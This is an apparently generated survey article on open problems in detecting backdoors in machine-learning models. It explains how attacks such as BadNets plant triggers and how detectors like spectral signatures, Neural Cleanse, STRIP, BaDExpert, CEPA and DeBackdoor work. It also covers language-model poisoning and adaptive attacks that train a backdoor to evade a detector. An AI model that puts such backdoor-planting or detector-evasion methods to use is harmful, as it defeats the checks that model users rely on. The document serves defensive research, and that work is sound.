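# Open problems in backdoor detection: adaptive attackers, shared benchmarks and defences that carry over between images, text and graphs

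## What a backdoor is, what a detector must decide, and which problems remain open

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. When an input contains a particular feature, the trigger, the model produces an output chosen by an attacker, the target. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves as its user expects. Research on backdoors grew rapidly from 2017, largely because users relied on others to train their models. Training a large neural network took weeks of computation on many processors, so users paid a cloud provider to do it or downloaded a finished network and adapted it to their own task. In both cases, someone else controlled what the network learned. Backdoor detection tries to determine whether that party, or anyone else with access to the data or the model, planted a backdoor.

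### A stop sign with a sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) illustrates the problem with two networks that find traffic signs in pictures from a car's camera and sort them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The researchers trained the clean network on a US dataset, and the backdoored network on the same dataset plus copies of some stop-sign pictures, altered to include a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and labelled "speed limit". On ordinary test pictures, the clean network averaged 90.0% accuracy and the backdoored one 89.3%. With the yellow square in place, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

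A buyer would normally check this network on pictures held back from training. That check would not reveal the backdoor, because none of those pictures contains the sticker, and a gap of 0.7 points could easily pass for ordinary variation between two training runs. A version whose trigger was a picture of a flower even scored 90.2%, slightly above the clean network. The backdoors did leave traces. In the yellow-square network, accuracy on speed-limit signs alone was 82.9%, against 88.3% in the clean one, and Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their sign networks that responded only to the trigger. But the buyer has no clean network for comparison and does not know the trigger, so much of backdoor detection consists of attempts to find such traces without either.

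The backdoor also survived retraining for a new task. After the researchers retrained the final layers of a backdoored US-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets right: 89.3% for the sticker network. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target: 90.3%. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write both as probabilities. Let f be the model, x an input with true label y, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the target. Then

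- clean accuracy = P[f(x) = y]
- ASR = P[f(T(x)) = t]

An attacker wants both to be high, the first to get the model accepted and the second to make the backdoor worth having.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In *SoK*, a study of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that researchers most often used rates of 1% and 5%. For large language models, the percentage can mislead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and found that the attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size. The rate needed therefore falls as the dataset grows, so an attacker could succeed without controlling 1% of the web.

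The sticker attack is a form of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the altered examples. A person looking through the training set might notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct, so the same person would find nothing out of place. However, the attacker has fewer examples to use, since the altered pictures usually have to come from the target class. In CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes, poisoning an entire class gives a poisoning rate of only 1%.

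Some attackers leave the training data unchanged, so inspecting it cannot reveal their backdoors. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) lists two other places to hide a backdoor: the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its architecture, which is how its computations are connected. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers erased all the weights of a model with a backdoor in its architecture, then retrained it on clean images. The backdoor kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.2%, while the ASR of an ordinary *BadNets* backdoor fell below 2% after the same treatment.

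### Four questions that share the name "detection"

Papers on backdoor detection address at least four different questions, and a good answer to one may not help answer another.

| Question | Who typically asks it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Which training examples are poisoned? | An engineer with sign pictures from many sources | The training data, and for most methods the weights of a model trained on them |
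| Does this finished model contain a backdoor? | A carmaker that has bought a sign classifier | The weights, or at least the ability to query the model; usually some clean samples; for some methods, many other models for comparison |
| Does this incoming input carry a trigger? | The operator of a car already on the road | The input, a running model, and clean samples to set the alarm level |
| What is the trigger? | An investigator who wants to confirm or repair a backdoor | Usually the weights and some clean samples |

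Which of these a defender can attempt depends on their access to the model. White-box access lets them see the model's weights, while black-box access lets them see only its answers to queries. Most methods also assume that the defender has clean samples, meaning inputs they trust to be free of triggers. Abad and colleagues call this assumption standard in the literature, but they object to the many methods that require clean data from the original training set, which people who download a model from a public repository rarely have. A few detectors work without clean samples, such as the one in *MM-BD* (2022), which doesn't need clean models to set its threshold either.

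Searching the training data for poisoned examples works only for someone who holds the data. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, therefore limit such methods to cases where the defender collected the data and trained the model. The carmaker in the table doesn't have the training data, which is a common position. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, concentrated on finished models because organisations get models from vendors and repositories and often cannot see how they were trained. Deciding whether a finished model contains a backdoor is called model scanning, and it can take a lot of computation. One scanner that Gao and colleagues review learns from examples to tell clean models from backdoored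 ones, and its user first has to train about 2,048 of each.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) distinguishes scanning a model from detecting triggered inputs, and the two tasks differ in practice. An input detector can wait until the attacker submits a triggered input, so it has the trigger available to examine. But it must decide immediately, which is a serious constraint in a moving car. Passing one input as clean also doesn't show whether the next input, or the model itself, is clean.

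Finding the trigger is the most ambitious of the four tasks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) treats it as the hard problem, and deciding whether the model has a backdoor as an easier by-product of the same calculation. An investigator who has a candidate trigger, rather than just a suspicious score, can add it to clean images and count how many the model misclassifies.

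The usual technique is trigger inversion, a search for an input change that makes the model behave as if a trigger were present. The search often finds a different pattern that has the same effect as the trigger. Such a pattern may be enough to detect the backdoor but not to remove it. Gao and colleagues cite a case in which a model retrained to ignore the recovered pattern still responded to the real trigger about half the time.

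### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, of which 10 contain a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones, so 9 of the roughly 509 flagged models contain a backdoor.

In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the share of those that the detector catches, and a its false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged models that really are backdoored is

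p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

which comes to about 1.8% here. A perfect catch rate would barely help: it would add one model to the 9. To make half of the flagged models genuine, the company would have to bring false alarms down from 5% to about 0.09%. Even showing that a detector is that good takes work. It would have to pass some 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm before a tester could be 95% confident of the figure.

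The figure of 10 in 10,000 is hypothetical, chosen for the arithmetic, and nobody has a good estimate to replace it. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions in a public repository and flagged many kinds of problems in 51,700 models, including some apparent backdoors in the architecture. Childress and colleagues class these backdoors as only suspected, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

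The 5% false-alarm rate, on the other hand, is realistic, and may even be too low. *MM-BD* sets its threshold so that in theory 5% of clean models will exceed it, and notes that three other detectors use the same level, including Neural Cleanse, an early and widely used trigger-inversion method. In practice the rate can be much higher. *SecurityNet* (2023) tested Neural Cleanse on public models reasonably presumed clean. Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of those trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small pictures, and 13.7% of those trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. At the higher rate, the company would have about 2,100 flagged models, including the same 9 backdoored ones. A person could dismiss most of the false alarms, but only by inspecting the supposed triggers. Two other detectors in the same test raised no false alarms.

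Detection is hard partly because a detector has to estimate what a normal model looks like, often from very little data. For a ten-class model, *MM-BD* bases this estimate on nine numbers. Harmless differences in training can also look like tampering. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, two clean models crossed the alarm threshold only because they were trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, but the original false-alarm rate was measured on models that all shared one training recipe.

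Other false alarms identify real weaknesses that no attacker planted. A clean model can learn a shortcut on its own, such as recognising cows from the grass they stand on, and an outsider can exploit that shortcut much as an attacker exploits a planted trigger. Such a weakness is called a natural backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that natural backdoors make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

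Published results do not always include the numbers needed for this arithmetic. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* criticises work that tests a detector only on backdoored models and gives no false-alarm rate for clean ones, which are the more likely case. Many studies include clean models but report only the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that the detector gives a random backdoored case a higher score than a random clean one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Because the ROC-AUC does not depend on how rare backdoors are, it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many of the company's 509 models deserve attention.

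### Three problems that surveys keep naming

The first open problem is the adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it. In 2020 Gao and colleagues predicted a "continuous arms race" in which such attackers would soon break each new defence supported only by experiments. They cited four well-known defences that adaptive attackers had already broken. The problem remained in 2026, when *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, which covers models that learn from images and text together, called existing defences "largely heuristic" and said they often fail against adaptive attackers.

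Childress and colleagues observe that most public collections of backdoored models, which are used to test defences, stay "largely static once released" while new attacks appear. A defence tuned to older triggers can therefore look robust on such a collection but fail against attacks the collection lacks.

The last problem is making defences carry over from one domain, or kind of data, to another. After several years of competitions that tested detectors on unseen models, Reese and colleagues concluded that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt even the general ideas that carried over. Gao and colleagues had noted in 2020 that most defences were made for image classifiers. By then, researchers had already planted backdoors in models for text, audio and graphs.

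## How detectors for image models work and what each one assumes

Many of the ideas in today's detectors date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers tested them on small images of digits, animals and traffic signs. Spectral signatures are used to find poisoned examples in a training set, Neural Cleanse scans a finished model, and STRIP checks incoming inputs. Each method relies on a side effect of early backdoors. Other backdoors lack these side effects, and researchers designed later detectors to rely on properties that are harder for an attacker to avoid.

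### Spectral signatures

In the sticker attack, the training pictures labelled "speed limit" include many real speed-limit signs and a few stop signs with a yellow square. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argued that a network trained on this mixture should separate the two groups in its representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each picture. The square alone is enough to predict the label, so training amplifies whatever signal the square produces in those representations.

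The defender needs the training data and an upper limit k on the number of poisoned examples in a class. The procedure is:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For one class, collect the representation R(x) of every example x, usually from a layer near the output.
3. Subtract the class average R̄ from each representation.
4. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
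6. Remove the 1.5k examples with the highest scores. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The direction of greatest variance is useful because a gap between two groups itself creates variance. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and Δ the difference between the average clean and average poisoned representation. The gap adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If that is large compared with the ordinary variation among pictures, v points roughly along Δ and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved that a cut-off can separate the groups, with an error of less than ε on each side, whenever

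‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper bound on the variance within either group in any direction. When 5% of the class is poisoned, the two averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart to meet this condition. At 1%, they must be about 24 apart. The researchers made no effort to find the smallest constant that would work, so the method can succeed with narrower gaps, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find.

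They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. In most runs, one round removed all or nearly all of the poisoned pictures. The worst result came from a backdoor with the target class "bird", where 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained. The first network had learned this backdoor poorly, with an attack success rate of 74.2%, so its internal signal was probably weak too. Even so, the retrained network classified only 2.0% of triggered pictures as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned pictures.

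Most of the pictures the method removes are clean. With a limit of 250 poisoned pictures, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed are clean. This hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the "bird" case, clean accuracy was 92.3% before removal and 92.6% after. The loss might matter more for a small dataset.

The method assumes that the network's internal representations of poisoned examples are separated from those of clean ones. A more varied class could hide this separation, so the researchers merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and added poisoned cars to it. One round of the method still removed every poisoned car. But the same calculation failed on raw pixels, so the method depends heavily on what the network has learned.

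A backdoor violates the assumption if its poisoned examples have much the same representations as clean examples of the target class. Abbasi and colleagues describe clean-label attacks that manipulate representations in this way. Activation clustering, a related method that groups examples by their representations, provides indirect evidence. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to judge incoming pictures. The adapted method had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 against the *BadNets* patch, but only 0.54 against a faint pattern blended into the whole picture and 0.47 against slight warping, both close to guessing.

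Spectral signatures remain in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies almost the same score in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Neural Cleanse

Even without the training data, the carmaker can measure how easily its sign classifier's output changes. Making a clean model classify every sign as "speed limit" normally requires altering a large part of each picture, but in the backdoored model a small yellow square is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference as a test. For each class, it finds the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of all other classes to that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

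A patch consists of a mask m and a pattern d. The mask gives each pixel a number from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (cover it completely), and the pattern supplies the colours. Adding the patch to a picture x produces (1 − m)x + md. For each class t, the search minimises

loss(f((1 − m)x + md), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the model f answers t. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how much a large mask counts against the patch. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the patch sends more than 99% of the pictures to t. It follows the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the answer, and therefore needs white-box access.

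Suppose the search on a ten-class model produces masks of these sizes, in pixels:

15, 62, 66, 70, 73, 77, 80, 84, 89, 94

The median is 75. The distances from it are 60, 13, 9, 5, 2, 2, 5, 9, 14 and 19, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 9. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data and gives 13.3. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. For the smallest mask, it is 60/13.3, or 4.5. Neural Cleanse flags small masks with an index above 2, so it flags this class as the backdoor's target. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well because the outlier would inflate it.

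In the same example, the test would miss the backdoor if the smallest mask had 50 pixels instead of 15, because its index would be 1.9. The test would also fail if five of the ten classes had backdoors. Replacing the five smallest masks with masks of 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 pixels lowers the median to 48 and increases the spread, so the smallest mask has an index of only 0.7.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. Two of the backdoored models shared a clean counterpart, so the test included only five clean models, which is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A detector with the 20.9% false-alarm rate that *SecurityNet* later measured on CIFAR-10 models would raise no false alarms on five clean models about three times in ten. In a model that recognised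 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse found the real target but also flagged 23 harmless classes. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, which the researchers cut to 1.3 hours by dropping unpromising classes early.

The recovered patches all worked as triggers, though they did not always look like the originals. In the traffic-sign model, where the trigger was a 16-pixel square, the search found a mask of 14.7 pixels in the same place. In a face model with a trigger of 3,481 pixels, it found a mask of 311 pixels in a different place.

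The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it is the same in every picture, and that few classes have backdoors. In the researchers' own tests on traffic-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, detection failed once the square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, and became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. A trigger that works only on certain classes, such as stop signs but not warning signs, requires a separate search for every pair of original and target classes, which would mean 1,806 searches instead of 43 for the traffic-sign model. The researchers tried this pairwise search on one digit model, and it succeeded.

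A trigger that alters the whole picture, or differs from one picture to the next, violates the assumption more thoroughly. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) pointed out that methods of this kind search for a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change of artistic style. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a second network generates a new trigger for each picture, so there is no single patch to recover. Xie and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to find and remove backdoors from CIFAR-10 models. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 3.9% for a *BadNets* patch, but only from 93.7% to 81.6% for the warping trigger and from 91.9% to 90.5% for the blended pattern.

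### STRIP

The operator of a car already on the road can also disturb each incoming picture and see how the model's output changes. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) does this by blending the picture with others. For example, it might superimpose a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn on a handwritten 8. A model's output usually varies because each blend looks different. But if the 8 carries a trigger whose target is 7, a backdoored model classifies every blend as 7. STRIP relies on the trigger working on any picture, which is what the attacker wants.

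To turn this into a score, the program blends the picture with N clean ones and records the probability yᵢ that the model gives each class i. It then computes the entropy of each answer,

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and averages the N results. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class, and about 3.3 when it spreads it evenly over ten. A low average suggests a trigger. Strictly speaking, the score measures how unsure the model is about each blend, and not whether its answer changes from one blend to the next. A model that answered every blend confidently but differently would also have a low score. The method works because blends of clean pictures tend to leave the model unsure.

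The operator can set the cut-off without seeing a trigger. For one CIFAR-10 model, clean pictures had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the entropies follow a normal distribution, about 1% of clean pictures should fall below 0.28, so the operator uses that value for a 1% false-alarm rate. At this false-alarm rate, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered pictures in each of its main CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign tests. It missed 1.85% of triggered digits when the trigger was a small square.

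STRIP needs only black-box access and is fairly fast. Ten blends were enough for the traffic-sign model and added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that the model took to classify a picture. Trigger size matters much less for STRIP than for Neural Cleanse. STRIP made no errors on a semi-transparent Hello Kitty trigger that covered the entire picture.

STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending with any other picture. A trigger that works only on certain classes violates this assumption, because a blend may no longer resemble those classes. Gao, Xu and colleagues tested a trigger that worked on 98.2% of pictures from seven classes but on fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. They concluded that STRIP could not reliably detect such a backdoor unless the defender already had triggered examples.

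Blending can also erase a trigger. *MISA* (2021) gives an example in which a clean picture has white pixels exactly where the trigger is, and the two cancel out. It also shows traffic-sign models in which pictures with a trigger on their main part produced higher entropy than clean pictures, whereas STRIP relies on triggered pictures producing lower entropy.

Later tests confirmed the problem but disagree about its size. Xie and colleagues measured a ROC-AUC for STRIP of 0.99 against the *BadNets* patch, but 0.50 against warping, 0.47 against the blended pattern and 0.40 against SIG, a clean-label attack with a pattern across the whole picture. A value below 0.5 means triggered pictures tended to look more normal than clean ones. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), which took most of its comparison figures from an earlier paper, reports that STRIP detected 92% of blended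 triggers on CIFAR-10, with 4% false alarms, but none on handwritten digits. "Blended" covers patterns of very different strength, so a single success rate for STRIP against blended triggers would mean little. These differences in strength may also explain much of the disagreement.

The idea behind STRIP is also used to clean training data. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that poisoned examples withstand small adversarial changes better than clean ones. They use this to pick out a few examples that are probably clean, then make a backdoored model forget them. The altered model misclassifies clean examples but still recognises poisoned ones, which makes it possible to separate the two in the rest of the dataset. Unlike spectral signatures, the method doesn't need an estimate of how many examples are poisoned. In tests with eight attacks on four image collections,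 the average ASR after retraining was almost zero. The same paper cites a defence that relies on the opposite observation, that poisoned examples are more sensitive to transformations. Both could be true, since faint noise leaves a trigger patch in place, while a crop or rotation may cut it off or move it.

### BaDExpert: isolating the backdoor

Neural Cleanse relies on a guess about the kind of trigger to look for. Xie and colleagues avoided this by extracting the backdoor's behaviour without identifying the trigger. They copy the suspect model and briefly train the copy on clean pictures with wrong labels, moving each label to the next class in the list. The copy soon loses its ability to classify ordinary pictures. If the training is gentle enough, it still responds to the trigger, because none of the new examples contains it. They call this copy a backdoor expert.

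If the expert then gives an incoming picture the same label as the original model, the picture is suspicious, since the expert should recognise only triggers. A second copy, trained briefly on correct labels, improves the test because such training tends to weaken a backdoor while preserving normal performance. The program divides the second copy's confidence in the original model's predicted class by the expert's confidence in that class, and rejects the picture if the result is low.

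Say the original model classifies a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit". The expert gives that class a probability of 0.90 and the second copy gives it 0.30, so the ratio is 0.33. For an ordinary stop sign, the original answers "stop", to which the expert gives 0.05 and the second copy 0.95. The ratio is now 19, and the picture passes. (These numbers are invented, but the scores in the paper separate in the same way.)

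On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 clean pictures, BaDExpert had an average ROC-AUC of 0.990 against 12 attacks and never fell below 0.96. STRIP averaged 0.70 on the same attacks. BaDExpert reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points, because a rejected clean picture counts as an error. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, its ROC-AUC was at least 0.999 in every test. With only 200 clean pictures, its ROC-AUC against the blended pattern on CIFAR-10 dropped to about 0.90.

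BaDExpert assumes that a model's backdoor can be separated from its normal skills. A backdoor that depends on normal recognition, such as an all-to-all backdoor, violates this assumption. An all-to-all backdoor sends each class to a different target, so the model has to recognise the object before it can give the attacker's answer. BaDExpert still had a ROC-AUC of 0.955 against this backdoor, which suggests that the separation does not have to be complete. Its lowest result was 0.870, against an adaptive attack that the researchers designed themselves.

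### CEPA: searching inside the network

CEPA keeps the trigger search but moves part of it from the pixels to an internal layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a warp changes different pixels in every picture, but the network must respond similarly to all of these changes to have learned the trigger. Even a sticker changes each picture differently, depending on what it covers.

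For each possible target t, CEPA gives every clean picture x its own small change δₓ. It looks for changes that send the pictures to t and also shift the internal representation h by nearly the same amount μ. The search minimises the average of

−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖h(x + δₓ) − h(x) − μ‖²

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to t. The first term rewards reaching the target, and the second penalises pictures whose internal shift differs from the common one. A class is suspicious if μ is unusually large, or if the individual shifts vary unusually little relative to its size. CEPA compares the classes by median absolute deviation, with the same threshold of 2 as Neural Cleanse.

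Li and colleagues tested a patch, a warp, a blended Hello Kitty and a faint chessboard pattern on CIFAR-10, using ten clean pictures per class. These are the anomaly scores for the size of the common shift at two layers:

| Layer | Patch | Warp | Chessboard | Blended | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |

The detector clearly identifies all four triggers at layer 5 but misses the chessboard completely at layer 13. It therefore assumes that the trigger produces a common shift in a layer that the defender examines. A backdoor whose effect is scattered at that layer would violate this assumption.

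The researchers suggest checking several layers with both measures and raising an alarm if any score reaches 2. In their own results, this rule would have wrongly flagged the only clean CIFAR-10 model in the table, which scored 2.02 at layer 13 on the second measure, the one that compares the variation in the shifts with their size. Checking more layers gives a detector more chances to find a backdoor but also raises the risk of false alarms, and one clean model is far too few to estimate how often they would occur.

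CEPA is also slow. Scanning a CIFAR-10 model took about two hours, six times as long as training it, and scanning a CIFAR-100 model took about 40 hours. CEPA easily passed the paper's one adaptive test, but the attack was weak. It had an ASR of only 75% even though it altered half of the training data.

### DeBackdoor: searching with little data and no access to the weights

Neural Cleanse and CEPA both need the model's weights, but a carmaker may receive only a program it can run but not inspect, and a few sample pictures. DeBackdoor is meant for this situation. It assumes that any useful backdoor must have a trigger with a high attack success rate (ASR), so it tries out candidate triggers and keeps the ones that work better.

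The difficulty is that ASR gives a search little guidance. If a small improvement to a candidate doesn't change the model's answer on any picture, the ASR stays exactly the same. Popovic and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth version. For each triggered picture, let g be the probability that the model gives to the target minus the highest probability that it gives to any other class. The picture then contributes

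1 / (1 + e^(−λg))

to the average, where λ controls how closely the curve follows the original all-or-nothing count. With λ = 10, a candidate that narrows the gap from −0.2 to −0.1 raises this value from 0.12 to 0.27. The ordinary ASR would be zero in both cases.

The search uses simulated annealing, a standard method for problems where a search can easily get stuck. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as recolouring a pixel or moving the patch. It keeps every change that improves the score. To escape from triggers that no small change can improve, it also keeps some changes that worsen the score, often at first and almost never towards the end. The researchers used 10,000 steps and found that 32 clean pictures were enough. Each class took about a minute or less on one graphics processor. In theory the method finds the best trigger if it runs for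 long enough, but a search of fixed length that finds nothing does not prove that a model is clean.

The user must also tell the program what kinds of trigger to try. It has templates for patches, blended patterns, warps and faint noise, among others. For a warp, it searches over the settings that generate the distortion, so it can recover a trigger that looks different in every picture. It also detects LIRA, an attack that generates new noise for each picture, because models backdoored this way also respond to a fixed noise pattern.

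On a public set of 2,000 clean and backdoored models, DeBackdoor had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for every combination of trigger type and dataset except patches on handwritten digits, where it fell to 0.90. Some of those patches covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, large enough to change the digit's shape. When DeBackdoor identified the wrong target class for a backdoored digit model, that class was always 8. Other digits are easy to turn into an 8, which creates a natural backdoor.

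The comparison with the older detectors is clearest where their assumptions fail. The first row below is for a patch that works on only one class of CIFAR-10. The second is for a planted backdoor whose trigger is a natural feature. Pictures of rams produce the target only when the ram is in a green meadow.

| Trigger | DeBackdoor: detected / false alarms | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
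| Patch that works on one class | 88% / 4% | 7% / 5% | 0% / 2% |
| Ram in a green meadow | 100% / 0% | 0% / 3% | 8% / 5% |

DeBackdoor also had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 against both warping and LIRA, but a user with a single model needs a fixed cut-off. The researchers used 95% for warping, where the best trigger for a backdoored model averaged at least 97.8%. For LIRA, the average was 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and only 59.3% on traffic signs when each class had its own target. The carmaker would clear many of those backdoored models if it used a 95% cut-off.

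DeBackdoor assumes that the real trigger, or something that works like it, fits one of its templates. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which may miss a new type of attack until someone adds a description of it. Neural Cleanse has the same limitation but uses only one template. DeBackdoor can therefore search for a wider range of triggers, but it still relies on guessing what form the trigger takes.

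### Signals, assumptions and known failures

| Detector | Signal | Assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Some examples of a class lie far out along its direction of greatest variance | Poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones inside the network | Left 57 of 250 poisoned pictures when the network had learned the trigger poorly |
| Neural Cleanse | One class needs a much smaller mask than the others | The trigger is small and fixed, and few classes have one | Squares larger than 14 by 14 on pictures of 32 by 32; warps and blended patterns |
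| STRIP | The model stays confident when the picture is blended with others | The trigger survives blending with any picture | Triggers that work only on certain classes; warps |
| BaDExpert | A copy without normal skills agrees with the original model | The backdoor works separately from normal recognition | ROC-AUC fell to 0.870 against an attack designed for it |
| CEPA | Different pictures need a similar, large internal shift to reach one class | The shift appears in a layer that the defender examines | Missed the chessboard at layer 13, where one measure also put a clean model above the threshold |
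| DeBackdoor | A search finds a trigger with a very high success rate | The trigger fits a template on the user's list | Large patches on handwritten digits; types of trigger without a template |

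## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Each detector in the table above relies on a published assumption, so an attacker can read about it and plant a backdoor that violates it. An adaptive evaluation measures how a detector performs against such an attacker, whereas tests on standard backdoors only show how it performs against an attacker who knows nothing about it.

### Searching for the worst backdoor

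The tester starts by fixing the defence completely, including its alarm threshold, and then sets limits for the attacker. These cover what the attacker knows (the method, say, but not the defender's clean samples) and what the attacker controls (a few training pictures, or the whole training run). They also cover what the backdoor must achieve, such as an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 90% at a cost of no more than 2 points of clean accuracy. Within those limits, the tester looks for the backdoor that the defence catches least often. If A is the set of all attacks within the limits, the aim is to find

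min over a in A of P[the defence catches attack a]

Nobody can try every attack in A, so a search can only put an upper limit on this minimum. Suppose a tester tries five attacks, and the detector catches the hardest of them 30% of the time. The worst case is then 30% or less, whatever the other attacks do. If the detector catches all five every time, the worst case could still be zero, because a sixth attack might always get through. How much a passed test shows therefore depends on how thoroughly the tester searched for attacks.

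When the attacker controls training, many adaptive attacks take the same general form. The tester adds the detector's own statistic to the quantity that training minimises:

L_clean + L_backdoor + λS

L_clean measures the model's errors on ordinary inputs, and L_backdoor measures how far it is from producing the target on triggered inputs. S is the number the detector treats as suspicious, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0, the attack is an ordinary backdoor. If λ is very large, the model may look clean, but the backdoor may no longer work. A backdoor that both works and escapes detection, if one exists, requires a λ between these extremes, and the tester may need to try many values to find it.

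Training a model to evade a detector requires a detection score that can be reduced in small steps. Many detectors compute their score with a search, a ranking or a vote, so the tester has to substitute a smooth approximation. If the approximation is poor, the attack fails and the detector looks stronger than it is.

### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

Work on adversarial examples showed how misleading a passed test can be. These are ordinary inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, even if it has no backdoor. In 2017, almost none of the published defences against adversarial examples had faced an adaptive attack. By 2018 a third had, and by 2020 nearly all of them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three leading conferences, although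 almost all of the designers had run adaptive tests. Most of the thirteen added no robustness.

The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Some designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had optimised a quantity that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so their attack could have failed even with a perfect search. One defence made the model's output change erratically when the input changed slightly. This hid the gradients that most attacks follow, but a different attack could still find the model's mistakes.

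Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they reported on every defence they chose, and all the designers who replied accepted that the attacks worked. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each has to fit its defence.

Testing against an attacker who knows the defence is harder for backdoor detectors than for defences against adversarial examples. An adversarial-example attack might take a thousand small steps on one picture, whereas most attacks on a backdoor detector require training at least one new model, and usually several, for each attempt. Testers therefore have a strong reason to stop early.

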